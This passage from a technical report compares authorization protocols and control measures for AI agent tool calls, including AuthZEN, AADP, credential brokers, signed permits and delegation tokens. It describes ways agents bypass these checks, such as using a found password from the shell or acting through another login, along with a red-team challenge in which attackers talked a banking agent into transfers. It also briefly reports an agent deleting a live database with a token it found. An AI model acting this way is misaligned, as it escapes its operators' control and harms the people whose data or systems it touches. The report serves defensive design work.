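{"subject":  {"type": "agent", "id": "support-agent"},
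 "action":   {"name": "send_email"},
 "resource": {"type": "email_address", "id": "office@accountant.example"},
 "context":  {"source_labels": ["customer_record"], "approvals": []}}
```

The decision point would answer:

```json
{"decision": false,
 "context": {"reason": "No approval on file for this record"}}
```

The standard defines the four parts but not the names the company uses inside them. Any AuthZEN decision point can read this request, but it can apply the rule only if `source_labels` means the same thing in its policy as in the harness.

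A decision is either true or false, so there is no separate verdict for "ask a person". The reply's context can carry a reason, an instruction or a condition, but the standard doesn't define the format. A conditional "true" is risky because an enforcement point that doesn't understand the condition "MAY" reject the decision, but doesn't have to. If the decision point allows the email on condition that the order history is removed first, the enforcement point may still send it unchanged. The company should therefore return "true" only for emails that can be sent as they are.

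An enforcement point can also send several requests at once, for example one for each recipient of an email. The decision point stops at the first refusal in `deny_on_first_deny` mode and at the first approval in `permit_on_first_permit` mode. If an email is addressed to a colleague and the accountant, the decision point could stop after approving the colleague in `permit_on_first_permit` mode, and a gateway that treated this as approval for the whole email would send it to both.

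The OpenID Foundation's specification (2026) assumes that the decision point trusts the enforcement point to send correct values, so, as with ACS, a missing record label can lead to a wrong approval. The decision point can sign its reply so that the enforcement point can detect changes made by a proxy, but signing the reply doesn't correct errors in the request.

### Why an error is not a decision

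AuthZEN requests usually travel over the web, where every response has a status code. A refusal arrives with code 200, which means success, because the decision point processed the request successfully. The refusal itself is in the body of the response. Codes such as 401, 403 and 500 mean that something went wrong with the request or its processing, and that there is no decision.

A programmer used to ordinary websites can easily get this wrong. A gateway that checks only for a success code would send every email that the policy refuses. Code 403 is also an error here, although its name, "Forbidden", sounds like a refusal. If the gateway's own login has expired, it gets a 401 for every email. A gateway that treats the 401 as a refusal keeps the records safe, but the agent then tells customers that company policy forbids their requests, and the manager receives approval requests that can't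 fix the expired login.

An error should therefore block the email and alert an engineer, but the agent shouldn't receive it as a verdict. In a group of questions, the decision point can report a failure on one of them as `"decision": false` with the error in the context, so the gateway has to read the context to distinguish an error from a denial.

### How COAZ translates a tool call

Something has to turn an MCP tool call into AuthZEN's four parts. COAZ, short for "Compatible with OpenID AuthZEN", is a proposed way to do it. In the February version by Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, the tool server declares the translation in the list of tools that it sends to harnesses and gateways. In July the proposal became two drafts, a general framework and a version for MCP, with the new syntax shown by Tulshibagwale and Olivier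 (2026), in *Getting Cozy with COAZ*. In that syntax, the email server's mapping might look like this:

```json
{"evaluation": {
   "subject":  {"type": "identity", "id": "$token.sub"},
   "action":   {"name": "$tool.name"},
   "resource": {"type": "email_address", "id": "$params.to"},
   "context":  {"agent": "$token.?client_id", "text": "$params.body"}}}
```

Here `$params` stands for the call's arguments and `$token` for the access token that came with it, which identifies the account and the agent. When the agent tries to email the accountant, the gateway fills in the values and sends the result to the decision point before it forwards the call:

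```json
{"subject":  {"type": "identity", "id": "support-desk@company.example"},
 "action":   {"name": "send_email"},
 "resource": {"type": "email_address", "id": "office@accountant.example"},
 "context":  {"agent": "support-agent", "text": "..."}}
```

The mapping leaves out the record label and the list of approvals that were in the harness's own request, because it draws only on the call and the token, and neither contains the session's history. The gateway would have to add the label, or the decision point would have to store the earlier lookup, which AuthZEN allows but doesn't describe. *NLgov Profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0.0* (Trimpe), the Dutch government's adaptation of AuthZEN, recommends including a trace ID in the context, which the decision point or a gateway could use to connect the email to the lookup.

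The enforcement point needs no configuration of its own because the mapping arrives with the list of tools, according to slides from a speaker at the MCP Dev Summit (2026) whose employer helped write COAZ. But this means the server chooses which facts the policy receives, so a company using the server should review each mapping and watch for changes, as it does with tool descriptions.

COAZ also affects what the harness receives after a refusal. *MCP authorization standards* (Olivier, 2026) reports that the MCP version returns a denial to the harness as a protocol error, so the tool can't run and the harness can't overlook the refusal. Olivier co-founded Cerbos, which sells a decision point. The gateway therefore receives the refusal as a successful response, while the harness receives it as an error. The harness has to read the error's contents to tell the agent whether to seek approval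 or try again later.

### The dispute over canonical mappings

In March 2026, members of the working group disagreed about how much COAZ should prescribe. Some wanted canonical mappings, a fixed, shared translation of MCP's concepts. In *Updated COAZ proposal*, posted to the group's mailing list, Auto De Medeiros (2026) compared two checks a server could make for a tool called `get_file`. It could check whether the user may call the tool with the path of a secret file, or whether the user may read that file.

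Auto De Medeiros, who works at Bloomberg, preferred the second question for most tools, because the systems behind them usually already have permissions for reading files. COAZ supports this by letting each server write its own mapping. For other MCP requests, such as listing the available tools, Auto De Medeiros wanted canonical mappings, since existing permissions are unlikely to cover them.

In *Updated COAZ proposal*, Babeanu (2026), of the identity company IndyKite, wanted the group to agree on the translation first and leave how servers advertise it to a separate profile for MCP. Another member, Martin Besozzi, warned that changing MCP's tool descriptions would require the MCP community's approval and support in its developer kits. Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Updated COAZ proposal*, replied that the translation needed no such approval. Tulshibagwale added that COAZ used the tool's name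 as the action by default, and argued that most servers are concerned only with tools.

The second kind of question would be much more useful for the company's rule. The email, chat and file-sharing servers could all check whether the agent may "release" a "customer record" to a given recipient, and one policy would cover them. But this works only if three independent server authors choose the same words, which COAZ doesn't specify. A canonical mapping would be predictable, but if it treated `send_email`, `post_message` and `share_file` as three actions, the company would need a condition for each.

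The July drafts give every MCP method a default mapping that individual tools can override, which looks like a compromise. The mapping has no shared name for sending confidential data out, so the company still needs its own table of what each tool does.

### Asking again after an approval

A plain AuthZEN refusal gives the enforcement point no standard way to seek the manager's approval. The AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile (ARAP) would add one. As defined by McGuinness (2026), in *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile*, the decision point can mark a refusal as one that an approval could change:

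```json
{"decision": false,
 "context": {"evaluation_id": "eval-417",
             "reason": "approval_required",
             "access_request": {"template": "record_release",
                                "expires_at": "2026-12-07T10:15:00Z"}}}
```

The gateway blocks the email and submits an access request that refers to this refusal. It gets back a task handle, an ID for checking on the request later. Once the manager approves, the gateway sends the original question to the decision point again and releases the email only if the new answer is "true". If the customer has withdrawn their request in the meantime, the decision point can still refuse.

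The refusal remains a refusal throughout, so an enforcement point that does not support ARAP blocks the email. The handle survives a restart, and another authorized program can take it over. This suits approvals that take hours or days. The expiry time in the example limits only how long the gateway has to submit the request.

However, the approval may cover more than the manager intended. ARAP always ties it to the subject, action and resource, but ties it to parts of the context only if the decision point has listed them as relevant in a form the gateway can't alter. In the COAZ request above, the email's text is in the context. If the decision point didn't list the text, the approval wouldn't be limited to the exact email the manager had read, so the company should make sure the text is listed.

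An approval service may require extra information, such as the purpose of the release, and can publish a form for programs to fill in. If the enforcement point doesn't have the information, McGuinness forbids it to invent it and requires it to either pass the request to someone who knows or treat the refusal as final. ARAP leaves the manager's side of the process, including notifications and the list of pending requests, to each product.

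### A decision point that keeps accounts

AuthZEN allows a decision point to remember earlier requests, but doesn't specify what it should remember. Saha (2026), in *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)*, makes this memory part of the protocol. The decision point keeps budgets, approvals and an emergency stop, and the enforcement point contacts it both before and after each action. With the company's rule, the exchange would go roughly like this:

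```text
-> decide   request A: release this order history to the accountant
<- propose  approval "apr-12"
            (the manager approves)
-> decide   request B: the same action, with approval_ref "apr-12"
<- permit   "int-40", with conditions: report_result, execute_within 10:20
            (the gateway sends the email)
-> report   "int-40": success
```

The decision point must save its record of the permit before it answers. If the gateway crashes while sending the email, the record will contain a permit without a result, and somebody can investigate. If the gateway doesn't know whether the email went out, it must report a timeout and must not resend it unless it can establish that the first attempt failed.

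Besides "permit", "deny" and "propose", there are verdicts for rehearsals, harmless reads and repeated requests. A permit can carry obligations, which are conditions the enforcement point must meet, such as acting before a deadline, keeping what it needs to undo the action, or running the action in isolation. An enforcement point that doesn't recognize an obligation must not act. This is stricter than AuthZEN, which allows an enforcement point to act on a "true" with an unfamiliar condition.

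If a request is missing a required field, AuthZEN returns an error, while AADP returns "deny" with the reason `malformed`. Saha wants the decision point to fail closed so that safety doesn't depend on how each enforcement point treats errors. But if the decision point's database is down, under AADP it should not report the fault as an ordinary denial.

#### A budget shared by three tools

Suppose the manager gives the agent standing approval to send a parcel carrier the delivery details of up to 100 customers a day, with at most 50 in any one action. The agent tries to send three lists of 40 customers each.

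| Proposed action | Customers | Check on this call alone | Left in the shared budget | AADP's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 40 | Allow | 100 | Permit |
| Shared file | 40 | Allow | 60 | Permit |
| Chat message | 40 | Allow | 20 | Deny (`budget_exhausted`) |

A check that evaluates each call alone allows all three, and the details of 120 customers leave the company. Separate daily counters for each tool would also allow all three. With AADP, all three tools draw on one budget, so the total stops at 80.

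The agent might also propose the shared file and the chat message at the same moment, when 60 are left in the budget. A check that reads the total first and updates it after sending would allow both. AADP requires the decision point to check and reserve the budget in one step, so it grants the 40 to one request and refuses the other. If the company runs several copies of the decision point, they must all agree on the totals.

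With reservations, an agent could use up the budget by collecting permits and never acting, so AADP releases a reservation if the permit's deadline passes without a report. But a gateway might send the email and crash before reporting it. The budget would then return to 100 even though 40 customers' details had already gone out. The company should have someone investigate expired permits before the agent can use that budget again.

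#### Approvals and irreversible actions

An AADP approval has a deadline, can be used only once and applies only to an equivalent action. The decision point evaluates the action again when the enforcement point resumes it, so an emergency stop still blocks an email that the manager has approved. AADP checks an action's parameters before involving a person, so that nobody reviews a request the policy would refuse anyway.

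According to the AADP draft's abstract, an agent never carries out an irreversible action on its own, but the detailed rule is narrower. AADP sorts actions into four tiers (observe, auto, auto_capped and confirm). If an "auto" action has no registered way to reverse it, it moves up to "confirm", where a person has to approve it. The rule doesn't mention "auto_capped", the tier for actions that may run automatically within a budget. An administrator could apparently put email to outside recipients in that tier and let the agent send messages that can't be recalled until the budget ran out.

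Some such exception is probably necessary, because even sending a note about a late parcel is irreversible. The company could treat standard parcel notes and record releases as separate types of action, setting a budget for the notes and requiring approval for the releases.

AADP trusts the enforcement point to carry out the action it described, so it doesn't protect against one that describes a parcel note but sends an order history. A signed permit tied to the exact action is planned. AADP is an individual Internet-Draft by Saha, an independent author. Such drafts have no IETF endorsement, even if they list "Standards Track" as their intended status. This version expires on March 5, 2027.

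### AARM's classes of action

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, describes what a complete control system should do and leaves the design to its builders. It sorts actions into four classes by how much the decision depends on the session:

| Class | Treatment | Example for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Always block | Emailing the whole customer database |
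| Context-dependent deny | Allow unless the session makes it suspicious | Emailing an outsider after reading a record |
| Context-dependent allow | Block unless the session justifies it | Deleting a record at the customer's request |
| Context-dependent defer | Suspend until more is known | Emailing an accountant whose address doesn't match the one on file |

The second class closely fits the company's rule. Errico's example is an agent that reads customers' personal data and then emails someone outside. The system can allow, deny, modify or defer an action, or require further authorization. Deferring is useful when a fact is missing. For example, a manager can't sensibly approve the accountant's email until someone has confirmed the address.

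Context-dependent allow is a more dangerous class because the user's stated intention can turn a refusal into a permission, and a stranger can state an intention too. Someone posing as a customer could ask the agent to delete "my" record, and the deletion would match the request. AADP instead records the agent's explanation for an action but never uses it in the decision, so nobody gains by "saying the right words". For actions that could do serious harm, AADP's position is safer. The company could still use the customer's request as a reason to ask for the manager's approval, without letting the request replace it.

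AARM's conformance requirements are meant to let buyers test vendors' claims. To conform, a system must intercept actions before they run, track the session, compare each action with both policy and the user's intent, enforce the decision, and store a record that reveals tampering. These requirements would rule out a product that only logs actions or judges each call in isolation. But two products could have all the required parts and still differ greatly in how well they judge intent.

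### The Open Agent Passport and its tests

The Open Agent Passport (OAP) is the only one of these proposals with a published test against attackers. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes it, and Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops it. The passport is a signed file that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. Before each tool call, a hook in the harness has the call checked against the passport and a set of fixed rules. The system then signs a record of the decision so an auditor can detect later changes to the record. The signature doesn't show that the decision was right or that the harness enforced it.

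OAP would need additions before it could enforce the company's rule. The design includes a verdict for asking a person, but the reference software had not implemented it as of March 2026. OAP checks actions and not their content, so it wouldn't detect an order history in the body of an email. It also evaluates each call separately. The example passport has a daily spending cap, but the rules can't use outside state, so they can't account for what the agent has already spent that day. A draft of the next version adds running totals.

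APort timed 1,000 requests in each of several configurations. Its online service took a median of 53 milliseconds, and 99% of requests finished within 77. These figures exclude network travel time, so an agent would wait longer. Checks on the agent's own machine took a median of 174 milliseconds because each one started a new Python program. Either delay is small compared with a tool call that takes a second or more.

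For the adversarial test, APort invited the public to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers and offered $5,000 for breaking the hardest of five levels. The agent combined a language model with OAP's policy check. By March 2026, the test had recorded 1,151 sessions and 4,437 decisions.

On the easiest level, the policy allowed any recipient and large amounts. Attackers succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). The model never proposed a transfer in 202 attempts, and the policy check allowed 581 of the 586 proposals that reached it. The success rate therefore mostly reflects how easily attackers could persuade the model. On the hardest level, none of 879 attempts succeeded.

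The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the policy on that level gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0. Such a policy blocks every transfer, legitimate or not. Uchibeke's discussion of the test's limits describes the same policy as allowing transfers to listed recipients, which doesn't fit those settings. The test does suggest that persuading the model didn't get attackers past the hook. To show that OAP can separate good transfers from bad ones, the test would have needed a policy that permits some transfers and a count of how many legitimate requests got through. Attackers also chose their own level, so the two groups may have differed.

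### Status and implementations

*Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (Jordan, 2026) reports that members of the OpenID Foundation approved the Authorization API by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions, and that the text can no longer be revised. Independent products were exchanging AuthZEN messages well before the vote. Aserto's *OpenID AuthZEN Implementer's Draft and Why it Matters* counted 13 compatible implementations of a preview version about a year after the group started in October 2023. Cerbos and the identity company cidaas now offer decision points, and cidaas documents its own in *Policy Decision API*. The OpenID Foundation (2026) announced that COAZ and ARAP became official working group drafts in June 2026, and both can still change.

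| Proposal | Status | Backers | Independent implementations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthZEN Authorization API | Final, January 2026 | OpenID Foundation | Several |
| COAZ | Working group drafts, revised July 2026 | AuthZEN group; authors from CrowdStrike and Cerbos | None known for the July version |
| ARAP | Working group draft, June 2026 | AuthZEN group; one independent author | None known |
| AADP | Individual Internet-Draft, September 2026 | One independent author | None known apart from the reference software |
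| AARM | Research paper, February 2026 | One independent researcher | None known |
| OAP | Version 1.0, open license | APort | None known outside APort |

Faults in onedoor, AADP's reference software, show why a second implementation matters. The draft represents amounts of money as text, such as "40.00", to avoid rounding errors. Saha reports that onedoor rejects this form when it checks limits on a call's parameters, so it refuses the draft's example. One of the five enforcement points written for onedoor also reports each action before carrying it out, which breaks the two-phase rule. An outside developer has built a test based on the draft, but it covers only the format of the records.

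A company can reasonably build its enforcement points around AuthZEN requests now, since that format won't change and the company can replace the decision point later. It can also follow rules from the drafts without adopting their message formats. Its own decision point can reserve a budget before an action and evaluate the request again after an approval, and its gateway can block any action whose approval carries a condition the gateway doesn't recognize.

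## Can the service that carries out the action do the refusing?

AuthZEN and the other proposals govern only the messages that use them. If the support agent finds the email account's password in a file, it can use a shell command to log in to the email service and send the order history without asking any decision point. The PocketOS agent deleted a live database in much the same way, using an access token it found while working.

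An agent can act with a login other than the one its company gave it, which Reece (2026) calls action through another path in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, a problem statement submitted to the IETF. Rules about the authority that the company gives its agent have no effect on what the agent does with the other login. The problem is worst for approvals, because if the agent runs with a manager's own login, no record can prove that the manager, rather than the agent, gave an approval.

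The company can respond by keeping working passwords away from the agent, or by having the email service refuse. The service handles every email from the account, whichever program wrote it. Surapani and colleagues point out that a check close to the resource is hard to bypass but has little context, often just the identity of whoever holds the credential. The email service has no record of the lookup or the manager's answer, so something has to supply that information.

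### A broker that keeps the password

A credential broker is a separate program that stores passwords and keys and uses them on the agent's behalf. In the most isolated design in Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, another draft submitted to the IETF, sending an email would take four steps:

1. The harness sends the request to the broker, with a session token that the email service wouldn't accept.
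2. The broker checks the token.
3. The broker adds the real password and forwards the request to the email service.
4. The broker passes back the response, without the password.

A shell command that contacts the email service directly now has no credentials to log in with. A stranger who tricks the agent into revealing its credentials gets only the session token. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a system for healthcare in which a broker runs beside each agent and also limits the destinations, number and size of requests. Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain all use some form of credential brokering, according to *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained*, a page by the vendor Infisical.

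Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested the broker made by their employer, Corvic AI. A program with no credential of its own made a request to GitHub, and GitHub accepted it as coming from a logged-in user. The researchers then looked for the credential in the program's settings, in common file locations and in requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and didn't find it. All 16 of their checks came out as expected. The test was small and covered normal operation, leaving out cases such as redirects to other sites. In a separate case, the broker put a key in the wrong part of a request. The key stayed secret, but the service rejected the request.

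Hiding the password from an agent doesn't prevent it from sending an email it shouldn't. Kenney and colleagues stress that an agent without any secret can still carry out a destructive action that its connection permits. They scored threats from 1 to 25 by their own judgment. With the broker, the score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many rights fell only from 20 to 15. If the support agent asks a plain broker to send the order history, the broker will log in and send it.

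A broker is more useful if it also applies the company's rule. It then works like a gateway, except that the agent can't bypass it to reach this account, because only the broker can log in.

Brokers concentrate credentials in one place. Hartman cites the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a program that many companies use to route requests to AI models and that holds their keys. The attackers took an estimated 300 gigabytes or more of compressed credentials, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities. Hartman's design therefore splits the broker into one component that makes all policy decisions and another that handles all credentials, so an attacker has to break into both to get everything.

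### A credential for one task

Sending every request through a broker adds a network step, and if the broker fails, the agent's work stops. The broker must also be able to parse each service's message format. Hartman therefore recommends giving the agent short-lived credentials where services support them. The agent requests access to a particular service and action for, say, 60 seconds. If the decision point approves, the broker uses its long-lived credential to obtain a short-lived one with fewer rights and gives that to the agent. The agent then contacts the service directly, and the credential expires without renewal. The large cloud providers already issue credentials like this.

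agentgateway (2026), a project that develops a gateway and so favors the first design, objects that the agent still holds a reusable secret, if only briefly. A service can make a stolen token useless by tying it to a private key and requiring proof of that key with each request. But according to agentgateway, most API keys and most tokens for business software come without this protection. It also wouldn't help if the agent itself misused the token, because the agent has the key.

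The more serious limit for the company's rule is what a token can express. Most such tokens follow OAuth, the standard for giving a program limited access to an account at another service. OAuth calls the permissions scopes, and Surapani and colleagues note that a scope such as `email.send` doesn't specify the recipient or restrict the content. A token with that scope lets the agent email the order history, as long as it does so within the minute.

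*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes tokens that list the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may use. The company could issue a token that allows `send_email` only to the accountant's address. But the agent could still send the accountant any number of records before the token expired, unless the token also specified the email's exact text and worked only once.

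### A permit for one exact email

A signed permit authorizes a single action. Only the holder of a private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. *An Enforcement-Point Profile for Authorization Receipts* (Schrock, 2026) describes how an enforcement point should use such permits, which the draft calls receipts. Schrock works for EMILIA Protocol, whose receipt format the draft relies on.

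Suppose the company's mail service rejects any message from the agent's account to an outside address unless it comes with a permit. The accountant's email would then go through these steps:

1. The harness writes out the sender, recipients, subject, text and attachments in a fixed form and computes a fingerprint of the result.
2. The decision point finds that the session contains a customer record and returns `allow_with_signoff`, which means that the email may go out once a named person approves it.
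3. The manager reads the email and signs an approval of that fingerprint, with a key the agent can't use.
4. The harness submits the email together with the permit.
5. The mail service checks the signatures and the expiry time, computes the fingerprint of the email it has actually received, and compares the two.
6. If they match, the service marks the permit as used and sends the email.

In simplified form, the permit might contain:

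```json
{"outcome": "allow_with_signoff",
 "action_hash": "sha256:9f2c...",
 "policy_id": "record-release@v3",
 "approver_id": "support-manager",
 "expires_at": "2026-12-07T10:15:00Z",
 "signature": "..."}
```

The mail service would treat different attempts as follows:

| Attempt | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The approved email | Sent | The fingerprint matches |
| The order history, sent from the shell with a stolen password | Rejected | There is no permit |
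| The approved email with more orders added | Rejected | The fingerprint differs |
| The approved email, a second time | Rejected | The permit has been used |
| A note about a late parcel | Sent | The decision point issued a permit without asking the manager |
| The order history, uploaded to another website | Not stopped | The mail service isn't involved |

The mail service can do all this without knowing what a customer record is. The rule is applied at the decision point, which has the session's history, and the permit carries the result to the mail service. The stolen password no longer matters for outside email. The upload in the last row is still a problem, so the shell still needs a network block.

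The parcel note shows a remaining weakness. The decision point issues its permit automatically based on what the harness reports, so if a record label is missing, it could still issue a valid permit for the order history.

Mail software may change line breaks or encode an attachment differently, and then even the approved email's fingerprint won't match. Reece would require both sides to declare how they translate between the approved form and the one the service carries out, and to treat an unclear translation as a failed check. Reece also wants a refusal to leave the permit unused, so that the manager doesn't have to approve the same email again after a formatting fault. As with AADP's budgets, the service has to check a permit and mark it as used in a single step.

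Schrock's draft also has a plain `deny`, which no approval can override, much like AARM's class of forbidden actions. The draft requires each enforcement point to be labeled by strength. In the strongest class, the service that makes the change also checks it. In the middle class, a layer between the agent and the credential checks it, and whoever controls that layer's code can bypass the check. The weakest class only keeps records. These labels would help a buyer compare products, although each operator chooses its own. Schrock describes the profile as experimental and not independently audited, and the draft expires on December 30, 2026 unless someone renews it.

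### Cloudflare's WriteGuard

The internet company Cloudflare already runs a simpler server-side check on its own agents. Roe-Meschke and Johnson explain in *WriteGuard* that the company's MCP servers at first only let agents read data. Before giving agents more power to change things, Cloudflare built WriteGuard, a layer that can block a call before the tool's code runs. It chose not to rely on harness controls, such as confirmation prompts, because they work differently in each harness and employees can turn them off.

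In WriteGuard, every tool has a risk tier and an on/off switch. Cloudflare's engineers keep their code in GitLab, and on the company's server for GitLab, WriteGuard lets agents read proposed changes without altering the request. If an agent adds a comment, WriteGuard labels it as an agent's work and logs it. Merging a change into the main code usually triggers a deployment, so Cloudflare has switched off the merge tool for agents, and WriteGuard blocks and records any attempt to use it.

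These settings apply to whole tools, which is too coarse for the support agent. Cloudflare's sample configuration puts the email tool in the same tier as the comment tool, so WriteGuard would label and log the accountant's email but allow it to be sent. Switching off the email tool would also stop the parcel notes.

WriteGuard also sits in front of GitLab and the mail service, not inside them, which would put it in Schrock's middle class. An agent with another way to log in to GitLab would bypass it. GitLab couldn't easily stop that agent itself, because Cloudflare's agents act under employees' accounts. Cloudflare chose this over separate agent accounts, which would have needed a second set of permissions and made it less clear who was responsible for an agent. But a mail service that requires permits only from agents must be able to tell agents from employees, so the support agent should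 have its own account.

WriteGuard is now in a private beta for Cloudflare's customers. Roe-Meschke and Johnson give no figures on how many harmful actions it has stopped.

### Passing limits to another agent

If the support agent hands part of its work to a second agent, the second agent's permissions should be no wider than the first agent's. Otherwise, a stranger who couldn't get the first agent to exceed its limits could have it delegate the task to an agent without them. For example, if the support agent may send the parcel carrier up to 40 customers' delivery details before noon, it may let the second agent send ten before eleven, but it may not let that agent send 50 or continue sending until evening.

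OAuth lets an agent exchange one token for a narrower one, and the new token can list the agents involved so far. Niyikiza points out that every handover then requires contacting the authorization server, and that the list is informational and doesn't prove that each step narrowed the permissions. Under Niyikiza's proposal, an agent could derive a narrower token by itself, and the service could check the whole chain of tokens without contacting the server that issued the first one.

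*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) describes a similar check. Each token includes a fingerprint of its parent, the token it came from, so nobody can attach it to a different parent that allows more. The service verifies every signature back to a key it trusts and confirms that no token allows more, or lasts longer, than the one before. It also checks that the sender holds the right private key, that nobody has revoked a token in the chain, and that the last token covers the requested action. A token may not leave out a limit that its parent had, because a missing limit would mean no limit.

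In *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the delegating agent signs each handover, and the authorization server checks that the new permissions are a subset of the old ones and adds its own signature. A draft on the IETF site that extends OAuth's "transaction tokens" to agents likewise has a server replace the token at each handover. Contacting the server takes time, but it can refuse a revoked token at once, while a service that checks tokens offline may be using an old list of revocations.

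The basic checks don't take much code. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a prototype of about 160 lines. It blocked a confused deputy, a stolen token, an attempt to gain extra permissions and a compromised sub-agent, all of which succeeded in the default setup. Its developers chose the four scenarios, so the result is weak evidence about attacks they didn't think of.

Narrowing each token doesn't limit the total, because the support agent could give its full allowance to each of several sub-agents and every chain would still pass the check. Asor leaves it to the issuer to control the number of sub-agents. Enforcing a total would require a shared budget like AADP's.

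Narrow permissions don't track where data goes either. The support agent could paste the order history into the instructions for a second agent that has never opened the database but is allowed to email outsiders. The approval requirement therefore has to be passed on with the delegated permissions. Reece would let later agents make it stricter but never remove it, and a service that doesn't recognize the requirement would have to refuse the action.

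Delegating to another company's agent is harder still. If the carrier's systems had to contact the support company about every action, they would be slower and would stop whenever the support company's server was down. The support company would also learn each time the carrier's agent used the permission, which the carrier may not want. Reece therefore asks for checks that use stored information and refuse the action when that information is too old. But the support company's rule requires approval before the carrier's agent receives a customer record, because handing over the record already sends it outside the company.

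### Do existing standards suffice?

Many security engineers would prefer to avoid a new protocol. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), whose employers include AWS, OpenAI and Okta, propose best practices that apply or extend widely deployed standards, including OAuth. According to the IETF's page of the same title, a working group's document has since replaced their draft, so the approach has more standing than the individual proposals for permits and delegation.

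A stronger version of this view is that a company needs only narrow permissions, a sandbox and OAuth. Services already check OAuth tokens, and each additional protocol is another thing that can break. The sandbox would keep the support agent's shell off the network, and the agent's accounts would have only the rights its job requires.

But the job requires the agent to read customer records and to email people outside the company. The agent uses one valid token to look up the order history and another to email it to the accountant, through a connection the sandbox has to allow. The email breaks the company's rule even though every check passes. Surapani and colleagues describe the same gap in the large cloud providers' permission systems, which don't check whether a call is safe given what the agent has already read.

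The company could enforce the rule with today's software by narrowing the agent's permissions. The agent would lose permission to send outside email but could save drafts for an employee to check and send. A separate tool could send parcel notes from a fixed template. This is probably the best solution for a company that sends few other outside emails. On a busy support desk, it would bring back the problem of approvers who stop reading.

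An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests also lets a token describe a particular transaction, which is more specific than OAuth's usual scopes. Liu and colleagues use it to put a policy in the token. The user first confirms the request in a browser, and the service then evaluates the policy before it acts. If the service refuses, it can send back a description of the authorization the agent still needs. In their example, the user allows the agent to add items under $50 to a shopping cart. That covers a class of actions, so to enforce the company's rule, the policy would have to name one exact email and expire after one use.

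The opposing view is therefore right about the format, since a permit could be an OAuth token, and both Asor and Niyikiza build their proposals on OAuth's formats. But ordinary permissions are not enough to enforce the company's rule. The decision point and the mail service must also agree on how to describe an email exactly and on who marks the permit as used, and a standard OAuth scope specifies neither.

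### What the remedy costs

Every service expected to refuse actions would have to change. Mail, chat and file-sharing services would each have to read permits, compare fingerprints and record which permits customers had used. They have little reason to start until many customers ask, and agentgateway's complaint suggests that most haven't even adopted the existing protection against stolen tokens.

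The company can enforce permits without waiting for its mail provider to change anything. It can run its own relay for outgoing mail, make the relay the only program with the provider's password, and have the relay require a permit for each message the agent sends outside the company. This combines the broker with the permit. But the company has to build and protect the relay, and it needs another one for each other service that can send data out.

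The party that runs the decision point also gains power over the agent's work. It can delay or stop any email that needs a permit, and it receives a description of each one. If a vendor runs the decision point, a vendor outage halts the company's outside support email, because the mail service must fail closed. The vendor could also raise its prices once the company's services depend on its permits.

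A faulty or compromised decision point is worse because, as Schrock acknowledges, the enforcement point will carry out whatever the decision point wrongly allows. If managers sign approvals with their own keys, the decision point can't invent one, but it could still classify an order history as a parcel note and issue a permit that needs no approval. The company should therefore run the decision point itself if it can. The relay should issue no permits and should accept automatic permits only for text that matches an approved parcel template.
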